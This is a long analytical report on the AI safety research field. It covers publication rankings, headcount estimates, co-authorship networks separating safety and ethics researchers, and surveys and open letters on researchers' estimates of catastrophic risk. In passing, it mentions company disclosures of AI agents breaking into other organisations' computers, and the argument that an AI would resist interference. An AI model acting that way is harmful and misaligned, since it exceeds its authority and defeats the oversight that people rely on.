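| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 494 | 51 | 83 |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 452 | 74 | 86 |
| Stanford University | 445 | 71 | 93 |
| University of California, Berkeley | 412 | 84 | 87 |
| Google | 363 | 200 | 119 |
| Georgia Institute of Technology | 358 | 53 | 73 or fewer |
| Technical University of Munich | 340 | 28 | 73 or fewer |
| Microsoft | 326 | 100 | 86 |

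(The seventh name is blank in ETO's table, but it is almost certainly Google, which ETO ranked among the top three in its previous edition and which appears nowhere else in the new one.)

The ten are big institutions with strong computer science, and none is a dedicated safety organisation. A ranking for almost any topic in AI would probably look similar. Together they account for at most 8% of the world's roughly 56,000 safety articles, and less if any article has authors from more than one of them.

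Google's articles are the most likely to be highly cited. A third are among the most-cited 10%, compared with a quarter of Tsinghua's and a fifth of Carnegie Mellon's.

ETO's separate list of companies shows how much its broad definition of safety research includes. Google and Microsoft lead the list, followed by IBM with 241 articles and Amazon with 194. Robert Bosch, which makes car parts and household appliances, is eighth with 93. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't in the top ten, so neither can have more articles than Baidu, which is tenth with 76. ETO counts work on reliability as safety research, and a company that needs a car's camera to recognise pedestrians has good reason to publish such work.

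The two rankings can't be merged, because the Tracker looked only for the names on its list. A university that isn't on the list wouldn't appear, however many safety papers it published. But both rankings suggest that much safety research comes from places that do all kinds of AI research, especially when safety is defined broadly.

### How many people work on safety full-time

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists every known organisation working on AI safety and estimates the number of full-time equivalent staff at each, counting two half-time people as one. It estimates 604 in technical research at 67 active organisations, and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy at 49 organisations. In 2022 the same author estimated about 300 and 100, respectively.

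The method is rough. For each organisation, the author looked at the staff page, LinkedIn and published research, then made "an intuitive guess". One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, while the dataset had 30. Another noticed that the dataset listed Apart Research twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other.

A third reader pointed out that the estimates for past years had risen between the two editions. The estimate of technical researchers in 2016 was under 50 in the 2022 edition and over 100 in the new one. If the author keeps finding people who were already in the field, the current figure is probably too low as well. This reader estimated that the true number was 50% to 100% higher, which would mean roughly 900 to 1,200 technical researchers.

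Part of the revision comes from an assumption in the new edition that each organisation has always been its present size. All 30 of DeepMind's safety researchers are therefore counted from the company's founding in 2010. The author agreed with another commenter that the resulting figure of about 50 people in 2015 was too high. Because the assumption inflates the early years, it also makes the estimated growth rate of 21% a year too low. One reader compared that rate with growth of perhaps 30% to 40% a year in capabilities research and thought safety was falling behind. That may be true, but the comparison can't establish it because the 21% is an underestimate.

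In the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) suggests that the people focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight", which would be a few hundred people. Olson calls this a rough estimate, and the column's main point is the imbalance between that headcount and spending on more powerful systems.

These headcounts are much smaller than the likely number of people who write safety papers. Roytburg and Miller found 3.2 different authors for every paper in their safety and ethics collection. At that ratio, the 2,182 narrowly defined safety papers that Silva and Oduro found from 2020 to 2025 would have about 7,000 authors, more than ten times the 604 full-time researchers. The comparison is a little unfair, because the headcount is for one moment and the papers span six years. But even if the true headcount was 1,200 and each person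 had replaced someone who left, that would make only 2,400 people, some of whom never publish at conferences. Most people who wrote these papers must spend much of their time on other work, or have since moved on.

### Authors with a single paper

Roytburg and Miller's collection of safety and ethics papers, which they built with keywords and a language model, has 20,690 authors. Only 4,564 of them wrote two or more of the papers. The other 78% wrote one. Roytburg and Miller label authors by the same rule as papers, using the keywords in all of a person's papers together. Subtracting the repeat authors from the totals gives the following:

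| Label | All authors | One paper | Two or more | Share with one paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure safety | 9,634 | 8,401 | 1,233 | 87% |
| Pure ethics | 7,264 | 6,261 | 1,003 | 86% |
| Mixed | 3,792 | 1,464 | 2,328 | 39% |
| Total | 20,690 | 16,126 | 4,564 | 78% |

The study has no data on what else people with only one safety paper wrote, so it cannot show how many of them work mainly in another part of machine learning. A one-time author might have 30 papers on computer vision, or might be a student who published once and left research. Only the first is an example of overlap. The obvious interpretation is that most people who write a safety paper have a career elsewhere in machine learning and return to it after one paper on jailbreaks or robustness. If that is right, the communities overlap heavily when measured from the safety side.

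The short period also makes one-time authors look more common than they are. If everyone in the field were a lifelong specialist who published a safety paper every second year, someone who started in 2022 would have two papers by the end of 2025, but someone who started in 2024 or 2025 would have one and look like a one-time author. In the collection, 49% of the papers date from 2024 and 2025, so many authors had little time to write a second. The collection also omits journals, preprints, and the 2025 editions of NeurIPS and ICML, and any missing paper can make a repeat author look like a one-time author.

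Mistakes in sorting papers have the same effect. If a researcher works on conservative reinforcement learning and the filter mislabels one of their papers as safety research, they count as a one-time safety author despite never having worked on safety in the narrow sense.

It is normal in science to write only one paper on a subject. Under Lotka's law, an old rule of thumb about scientific publishing, the number of authors with $n$ papers falls off as $1/n^2$, so 61% of authors have only one. The 78% is higher, but the period is short and the topic grew rapidly, so it isn't obviously abnormal. One could check by calculating the same share for another fast-growing topic, such as image generation, over the same years and conferences.

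### How to read a co-authorship network

A co-authorship network has a point for each author and a line between any two people who have written a paper together. In an invented example with five authors, Ana, Ben and Caro work on safety and have all written with one another. Dev and Eli work on ethics and have written together. Caro has also written with Dev. This network has five lines: three within safety, one within ethics and one between the groups.

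Homophily is the fraction of lines that join members of the same group. Here it is four out of five, or 80%. Path length is the number of lines on the shortest route between two people. The path length from Ana to Eli is three, through Caro and Dev.

Whether 80% is high depends on what would happen if the groups didn't matter. Researchers answer this with a null model, a randomised version of the data. Roytburg and Miller used two:

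- Label shuffling keeps the network as it is and deals out the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random. In the small example there are ten possible pairs of people and four of them would share a label, so the expected homophily is 40%.
- Rewiring keeps each person's number of co-authors and randomises who they are. This shows how much of a result comes simply from some people having many more co-authors than others.

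They ran each model 1,000 times and compared the results with the real network. They left out authors with only one paper, because including them would have made the network too sparse to analyse. The findings below therefore describe only the remaining 22% of authors.

### How separate safety authors are from ethics authors

Roytburg and Miller report a homophily of 83.1% and write that more than four in five collaborations are between people who work exclusively on one of the two subjects. Safety authors share 73.5% of their co-authorship links with other safety authors, and ethics authors share 68.2% of theirs with other ethics authors.

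If only the 1,233 pure safety authors and 1,003 pure ethics authors counted, and lines fell at random, the expected homophily would be

$$\frac{1{,}233 \times 1{,}232 + 1{,}003 \times 1{,}002}{2{,}236 \times 2{,}235} \approx 50.5\%$$

The two fields therefore appear much more separate than they would be by chance. But 51% of authors in the network are mixed, and the comparison with chance depends heavily on how they were handled. If mixed authors were a third group, random lines would give a homophily of only 38%.

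The published percentages show that there was no third group. For every 100 lines between safety and ethics, 73.5% implies 277 lines within safety and 68.2% implies 214 within ethics. Then

$$\frac{277 + 214}{277 + 214 + 100} = 83.1\%$$

which is exactly the overall figure. It would be a strange coincidence if lines to a third group were also in the total, and the same sum works for every other row of results that Roytburg and Miller publish.

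They also can't have left the mixed authors out. Every paper in the collection contains at least one keyword, which counts for all of its authors, so a paper by a safety author and an ethics author would give at least one of them a keyword from the other subject. Two pure authors from different sides can therefore never have written a paper together, and a network of only pure authors would have 100% homophily. They must have put each mixed author on one side, probably the side with more keywords, unless they used other labels that they don't describe. Either way, the 83.1% can't refer to people who work exclusively on one subject.

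The labels create another problem. Two co-authors share at least one paper, and that paper pulls both of their labels in the same direction. Suppose that half of all papers are about safety and half about ethics, entirely at random. Two people have two papers each, one of which they wrote together. If the joint paper is about safety, each of them ends up on the safety side with a probability of 3/4 (half the time the other paper is also about safety, and half the time there is a tie that a coin toss decides). The chance that they land on the same side is

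$$\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^2 = 62.5\%$$

Homophily in this example is well above 50% even though nobody has a preference about whom to work with. Label shuffling doesn't account for this, because it breaks the connection between people's labels and the papers they share. A better null model would shuffle the topics among the papers and then relabel the authors.

Roytburg and Miller's second network avoids most of this difficulty. Its points are papers, and a line joins two papers that share an author. Each paper is labeled from its own title and abstract, so sharing an author doesn't automatically make two labels alike. Homophily is 71.2%, compared with about 50% expected by chance. This is better evidence that the fields are separate, but it suggests they are less sharply so. Slightly more than half of the lines from safety papers lead to ethics papers.

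Roytburg and Miller attribute the gap between 83.1% and 71.2% to a few "bridge" authors who connect many papers across the divide. That may be part of the reason, but the way they labelled authors would also produce a gap in the same direction.

About half of repeat authors (51%) are mixed, meaning they have used the vocabulary of both subjects. If repeat authors had picked their papers at random from the collection, 59% of those with two papers would be mixed, and 81% of those with three. So people do specialise, though some of the mixing is only a matter of wording.

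Engaging with the other field's arguments is much rarer. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model, GPT-6 Luna, to score 3,536 safety and ethics papers on how directly each addressed the other field and how far it combined the two. They classed 95.4% as "disengagement". Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 acknowledged the other field without really connecting with it, 59 tried to connect the two fields, and 32 attacked the other field. Ethics papers were more likely to attack, while safety papers were more likely to acknowledge the other field or try to connect with it.

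A paper gets the lowest engagement score just for never mentioning the other field, although Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define "disengagement" as a refusal to take up the disagreement. Someone who has found a faster way to locate facts inside a language model has no particular reason to discuss fairness. It would help to know, for comparison, what share of machine translation papers engage with the arguments of vision researchers. The share is probably tiny, though nobody would say there is a schism between those fields.

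### Paths and bridges between the two fields

The path lengths are less dramatic than the homophily figure. Roytburg and Miller calculated how many pairs of authors could reach each other within a given number of steps:

| Steps | Safety to safety | Ethics to ethics | Safety to ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author are connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. Roytburg and Miller take this to confirm the schism. Yet ethics authors reach safety authors slightly more often than they reach one another, at both five and seven steps. The table mainly shows that safety authors are well connected among themselves and ethics authors are not. At seven steps, the difference between within-field and cross-field pairs is no longer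 statistically significant.

The expected figure of 21.5% is also too high for a shuffle of only people who had worked on a single subject. That shuffle should give 18.6%, the average of the three columns weighted by the number of pairs in each. The shuffle probably included mixed authors, who have more co-authors and so raise the expected figure. Measured against 18.6%, the shortfall is less than two percentage points.

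Roytburg and Miller also looked at who connects the two fields. They took the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors and checked how many ran through the people with the most co-authors:

| Paths that run through | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired network |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| The top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| The top 5%, after removing the 200 best-connected authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

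Well over half of the paths depend on the top 1%, about 46 people. With shuffled labels the figure is still 52.9%, so nearly all of this concentration is unrelated to safety and ethics. A few people with a great many co-authors hold the network together, and they would connect any two groups in it. Only about five percentage points of the concentration are specific to the two fields for the top 1%, and less than two for the top 5%.

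The share of paths through the top 1% falls to zero once Roytburg and Miller remove the 100 best-connected authors, so they call the connections extremely fragile. But those 100 include everyone in the top 1%, so the share has to fall to zero, and it does so in both null models as well. They also say that the real network loses connectivity faster than the null models do, but their table shows the opposite for the top 5%. Removing 200 authors lowers that share by 37 percentage points in the real network, 39 in the null model with shuffled labels and 59 in the rewired one.

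There is still a real but moderate division between safety and ethics among people who publish repeatedly on either. The network doesn't measure how far safety researchers are from machine learning researchers in general, because Roytburg and Miller removed about 96,000 of their 102,329 papers before drawing it, and with them nearly every collaboration on ordinary machine learning. If a safety researcher and an ethics researcher had written ten papers on optimisation together, those papers would not connect them in the network. Two safety authors who look isolated might both work mostly in a large group on translation. A network of all 102,329 papers would show the distance between safety and the rest of machine learning, and would probably also show safety and ethics authors closer together.

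### Collaboration within safety

*What holds AI safety together?* examines co-authorship in 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025. The two doctoral students in social science who wrote it chose the papers by hand, starting with landmark papers and checking their choice against reading lists by safety experts. The papers have 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. More than 95% of these authors are linked to one another, either directly or through a chain of co-authors.

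Universities are the most central institutions on the map. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers but are much less central, because their staff write more often with one another. Similar institutions cluster together, but there are also many ties between different kinds. The students compare the map to a trading zone, where universities, companies and non-profits exchange knowledge, money and computing power while staying independent.

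The students stress the role of people with several affiliations, many of whom moved between universities and companies in mid-career. Such people make up fewer than 10% of all authors but more than 60% of those with high betweenness, a measure of how often someone lies on the shortest path between two others. This difference is partly a result of how the measures work. An author with a single paper lies on no shortest path between others, because that person's co-authors are already connected to one another. Such an author is also unlikely to count as having several affiliations, because the students look for these across papers. Comparing only authors with two or more papers would show whether moving between sectors itself makes a difference.

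The choice of papers matters even more. A collection of famous work over-represents large teams, which make a network look well connected. This one has about nine authors per paper, three times the ratio in Roytburg and Miller's collection. One commenter said that MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers and suggested adding everything from the fellowship programmes, which would more than double the collection. It could also change the result about universities, because a fellow who does a project with a company mentor may list a university on the paper, and the paper then counts towards the university in the network. The students acknowledged this and planned to check it.

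Another commenter wanted to see the same map for capabilities research. The students said they meant to include a comparison, perhaps with capabilities or another area of computer science. They need one to support the idea that safety has an unusual structure, because other fields, such as vision research, might also be trading zones.

A small comparison between safety and other research is already possible with the figures of Strauss and colleagues for generative AI papers from five companies and six universities, which they counted both whole and divided among the authors' institutions. If a company's staff wrote all of its papers alone, the two counts would be equal. The more they write with outsiders, the smaller the divided count becomes. Dividing one by the other gives the average share of the credit that stays inside:

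| | Safety and reliability papers | All generative AI papers |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 255 of 383 (67%) | 1,272 of 2,157 (59%) |
| Universities | 438 of 795 (55%) | 3,140 of 6,104 (51%) |

Companies keep more of the credit than universities do, which fits the students' finding that the big laboratories are insular. Both keep slightly more credit on safety papers than on generative AI papers in general, so safety research may involve a little less outside collaboration. The difference is only four to eight percentage points, for a broad definition of safety and 11 institutions. It could also reflect the kind of work, since a company can't easily invite outsiders to help test its unreleased models. We might expect a larger gap if safety researchers formed a closed community within these institutions.

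## What machine learning researchers in general think about the risk

Safety papers made up only about 6% of papers at the large conferences in 2025, and even generous estimates put the number of full-time technical safety researchers at about 1,200. Surveys only partly support the explanation that most machine learning researchers work on other things because they don't think AI is very dangerous. Roughly two in five researchers give an outcome as bad as human extinction at least a one-in-ten chance, but very few name it as their biggest worry.

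### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

The best-known figures come from a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025). The researchers contacted people who had published in the previous year at one of five large conferences or in a leading journal, and offered to pay them. Between 5 and 24 October, 2,778 people responded, a response rate of 15%.

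They asked everyone to assume that unaided machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each person also answered one of three more direct questions about human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species:

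| What respondents gave a probability for | Respondents | Share giving at least 10% | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome | 2,704 | 38% | 5% |
| AI causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 47% | 5% |
| The same, because people can't control AI | 661 | 51% | 10% |
| AI causing extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 41% | 5% |

Grace and colleagues sometimes write "greater than 10%" for the last three shares, but "at least 10%" must be right for the question about control. If 51% of people had given more than 10%, the median would be above 10%. The distinction matters because many people probably answered exactly 10%, since it is a round number.

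Respondents gave higher estimates for extinction from losing control of AI than for extinction from AI in general. This is inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. But different people answered the two questions, and a four-point gap between groups of this size would arise by chance about one time in ten. Naming a cause may also have raised the estimates by making the disaster easier to imagine.

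Machine learning researchers in general take the danger seriously but think it less likely than the safety community does. Of those surveyed, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. When 59 leaders of the safety field answered a similar question before a summit in February 2026, their median estimate of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. They were a hand-picked group, but the difference is too large to ignore.

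Grace and colleagues also asked whether society should prioritise AI safety research more or less than it does now. They defined this as research aimed mainly at reducing risks from AI rather than making AI more capable. Of the 1,329 people who answered, 70% said "more" or "much more", up from 49% in 2016 and 68% in 2022. Because the definition is broad, and half of the respondents also saw an example about bias in AI, some of the 70% may have wanted more work on fairness or reliability rather than on loss of control. The extra example made no difference to the results.

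### What researchers worry about most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports an unpaid survey run from University College London between 20 June and 22 July 2024. The team invited 99,516 randomly chosen authors of AI papers on arXiv and analysed 4,260 responses, 77% of them from people at universities or research organisations.

The survey's reported response rate of 7.6% is based on the 7,595 people who started it. Only 5,318 people finished it, or 5.3% of those invited, and the final dataset includes 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited.

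Among the questions was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which respondents answered in their own words. The team read the 3,718 answers and gave each one up to three labels. These are some of the results:

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Loss of jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
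| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Superintelligent or sentient AI | 2.0% |
| AI being unsafe, with no details | 1.6% |
| People losing their agency or sense of meaning | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues emphasise the 3.4% and call it a corrective to the safety field's focus on long-term, speculative risks. That figure covers only part of what safety researchers study. The last five rows, which include existential risk and its neighbouring categories, add up to 12%, although the true total is lower if some answers received two of those labels. Karanam, a member of the team, acknowledges that the 3% is incomplete because a larger group worries about control or alignment. The narrow definition of safety also includes misuse. Someone who wrote that terrorists might use AI to engineer a virus would presumably be counted under malicious use, along with people worried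 about ordinary scams.

Only a small minority of respondents named anything like loss of control as a risk. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked how AI's benefits compare with its risks, 87% said the benefits were greater or equal, and 9% said the risks were greater.

### How both surveys can be right

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will eventually cause human extinction, and is almost certain that fake videos will distort the next election. Grace and colleagues would count this person among the 38% who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. O'Donovan and colleagues would probably record misinformation as the person's main worry. The two answers are consistent, because someone can rank misinformation above extinction and still give extinction a 10% chance.

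Grace and colleagues found the same pattern in their own survey. They asked 1,345 people how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information such as deepfakes came first, with 86% calling it a substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh by the share who called it an extreme concern, just behind bias. So the two surveys' findings about researchers' priorities differ less than their headline results suggest.

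It is unclear how firmly people hold the 10% estimate. With about eight billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction amounts to an expected loss of 800 million lives. Someone who believed that estimate and ranked worries by expected harm would be unlikely to put deepfakes first. Perhaps most people instead give more weight to harms they can already see, or perhaps they use "10%" loosely to mean unlikely but possible. To help decide between these explanations, researchers could ask the same people both questions and how they would trade one risk against the other.

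O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately avoided forecasts. They say in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that they valued the answers as a record of how researchers see the risks now, not as predictions. This is sensible, since Grace and colleagues also warn that expertise in AI is not expertise in forecasting. But the open question can't show how many researchers think a catastrophe is plausible, because a person who puts the chance at 20% and one who puts it at zero can both answer "jobs".

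### Whether the surveys exaggerate concern

Critics of the AI Impacts survey complain that its questions encourage worry. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part because so many of the questions came from an existential-risk perspective. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for the probability of extinction leaves people no room to describe the risk in another way. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. Open Philanthropy, which funds a good deal of safety research, helped pay for the survey.

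The wording of a question can change the answers. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would outperform people at every task, giving half of the respondents fixed probabilities and asking for years, and giving the other half fixed years and asking for probabilities. The first group put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues also cite an extreme example from Karger and colleagues, who asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in different ways and got estimates nearly six orders of magnitude apart. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events.

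Grace and colleagues think researchers' technical training may protect them from so large an effect, though they didn't test this with a similar list of odds. They found that people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities, which counts against the idea that the high estimates come from people who are unused to thinking about small probabilities. But the result could also arise because people who already feared AI spent more time thinking about it.

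Other surveys suggest that wording affects the size of the estimates more than whether researchers see any danger. In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers by Michael and colleagues, 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The survey didn't ask for a probability, and its 327 participants were only about 5% of the target population. In a 2019 survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors, 524 of the 2,652 people invited responded, and the median probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome was 2%, less than half the figure from the later survey. Karger and colleagues found that the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts but only 0.38% among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions.

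The second complaint is about self-selection, since the results will overstate the field's concern if worried researchers are more likely to answer a survey about the future of AI. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by paying respondents and revealing little about the survey's content in the invitation. They compared response rates across groups, found most of them similar, and saw no sign of a bias large enough to change the results much. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI.

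We can use these figures to see how much self-selection would matter. Suppose that people who give an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance were twice as likely to respond as everyone else. If $p$ is their true share of the field, then

$$\frac{2p}{2p + (1-p)} = 0.38, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx 0.23$$

The true share would be 23% instead of 38%, which is much lower but still nearly a quarter of the field. If instead the 10.3% of respondents who had thought extensively about the subject were all in the worried group, removing them would lower the share to (38 − 10.3) / 89.7, or 31%. Neither calculation shows that the survey is unbiased, but a small group of enthusiasts could not have produced the result alone.

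Self-selection could affect the London survey too, as O'Donovan and colleagues admit. They did not pay respondents, and a smaller share of those invited responded. They also invited social scientists who study AI and researchers in other fields who only use it. If people interested in AI's effects on society were more likely to reply, the results would overstate worries about jobs and misinformation compared with worries about control.

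### Whether concern has grown

Both surveys are old by the standards of AI. Shortly before the first one, the share of researchers giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance had fallen, from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. Since then, AI systems have become far more capable, and companies have disclosed cases in which their agents broke into other organisations' computers.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This looks like a sharp change. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked respondents which rate of global AI progress over five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current rate and 39% a faster one. Tech Brew (2025) reports that in O'Donovan and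 colleagues' survey the following year, about four in ten disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible and 29% agreed.

The three questions differ too much for these figures to show a trend. Some people who want progress to continue at its current speed would still reject developing AI "as quickly as possible". The answer options could also account for much of the apparent rise. If Grace and colleagues had not offered "current speed" as an answer, and the people who chose it had split evenly between slower and faster, the share in favour of slowing would have been about 48% in 2023.

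The sample matters at least as much, because researchers at frontier companies, university authors and people who sign up for a survey about self-improving AI might give very different answers to the same question. A headline of "more than half" is hard to interpret without the sampling method, response rate and exact wording, so for now it is weaker evidence than the two older surveys. Repeating the 2023 questions with authors from the same conferences would better test whether opinion has changed.

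### What open letters show

Public statements are a second, more recent source of evidence. The most relevant is Pacing the Frontier, which employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026. They warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing that work.

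The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the letter had 1,134 signatures when it came out, and SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down* later put the number above 1,300. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. At least some of the people who build the most capable systems are therefore willing to sign a warning about losing control of them.

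But the request is mild. As The Next Web points out, the signatories want to make it possible to slow down later and are not asking anyone to slow down now. Fortune (2026) calls the wording careful and slightly vague. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly to establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Leo Gao of OpenAI went much further, writing, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down" (quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Both signatures count the same, so we can't tell from the total how many signatories fear extinction and how many just want governments to have more options.

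Anthropic and OpenAI also officially endorsed the letter. Employees there risked less by signing than they would have by criticising their employer, and some may have signed because their colleagues did. Their signatures are therefore weaker evidence of personal concern than signatures against an employer's wishes would be.

The largest problem is that the letter shows how many people signed, but not how many read it and decided against signing. 1,300 signatures would be 26% of 5,000 people who considered the letter, but less than 3% of 50,000. The signatories are also employees of frontier companies and not necessarily researchers, whereas most people in the London survey work at universities. The letter is therefore good evidence that serious concern exists at the top of the industry, but poor evidence of how common it is among machine learning researchers.

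### Why there is more concern than safety research

Safety research can have a small share of papers even though 70% of researchers want it to have more priority. The 70% didn't say how much more, so someone who wanted safety's share to rise from 2% to 3% could have given the same answer as someone who wanted it to reach a third. They were also saying what society should prioritize, which doesn't commit them to doing safety research themselves.

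Grace and colleagues came closest to asking respondents about their own choices. They summarised Stuart Russell's argument that a highly advanced AI would carry out a request to the letter, even where the person meant something else, and asked respondents to rate the problem this raises. Of the respondents, 54% considered it very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

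This last answer might resolve much of the puzzle. If machine learning had thirty problems of equal value and researchers divided themselves evenly among them, each problem would get about 3% of the work. A researcher who thinks the alignment of advanced AI is no more valuable than the other problems should expect it to get a small share. On this view, what researchers work on roughly matches what they believe, and anyone who wants alignment to get a much larger share has to persuade them that the problem is unusually urgent as well as real.

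Respondents may have considered the problem important but not especially valuable to work on because they doubted it was tractable. Their answers on difficulty are consistent with this, but researchers often choose hard problems, and a hard problem may still be solvable with effort. Respondents may instead have thought it was too early to study systems that didn't yet exist. Grace and colleagues didn't ask for reasons, so we can't tell which explanation mattered more. If timing was the main reason, researchers should value work on the problem more now than they did in 2023.

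Another possible explanation is that many researchers are unfamiliar with the arguments about risk. In a 2025 survey of AI experts, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that nearly any goal would give an AI reason to gather resources and resist interference. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, but people who already worry have more reason to learn about them, so the survey can't show that teaching the concepts would lead to more safety research.

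The evidence for incentives is stronger, at least inside companies. For *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers and found that people at leading companies worried about automating their own jobs, while their employers increasingly made that automation a top priority. Axios describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Each company might prefer that everyone slow down, but one that slows alone falls behind without making the others stop. Governments face a similar problem. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), a Trump administration official argues that the United States can't pause because China won't.

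*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted on LessWrong in May 2026, applies the same reasoning to individuals. Researchers would promise to walk out only if enough others at the leading laboratories made the same promise. If worried researchers stay mainly because they think acting alone is useless, many should be willing to sign. If few signed, salaries, interest in the work or weaker concern would better explain why they stay. The pledge would be better evidence of researchers' concern than an open letter, because they would have to give up their jobs to keep it.

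Competition between companies can't explain the choices of a university researcher who is free to pick a topic. But academics depend on grants, reviewers and job offers, and most respondents to O'Donovan and colleagues' survey thought the technology industry had too much say in setting research priorities. Their answers show dissatisfaction with the agenda, but not that they would have chosen safety if they had been free to set their own.

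The surveys don't directly test whether limited access to models keeps researchers from working on safety, but the timing offers partial evidence. Between 2022 and 2023, support for giving safety research more priority barely changed, and respondents' estimates of the chance of an extremely bad outcome fell. Yet safety's share of papers at the large conferences rose steeply in 2024 and 2025. Greater concern could have caused that rise only if it grew after 2023 or takes years to affect what people publish. The arrival of chatbots that anyone could probe fits the timing better. Access may affect how much safety research people do even when their opinions stay the same, although chatbots also made the topic fashionable and easier to fund.

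Researchers may also think that safety is somebody else's job. Nearly a quarter of the answers to the open question in London were about people using AI maliciously, wrongly, too much or without thinking. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists are responsible for research and society for what it does with the results. But two-thirds of respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for those systems' effects in the real world. These respondents may have been thinking of companies, since a person who writes a paper on faster training might not feel like the creator of the products that use it.
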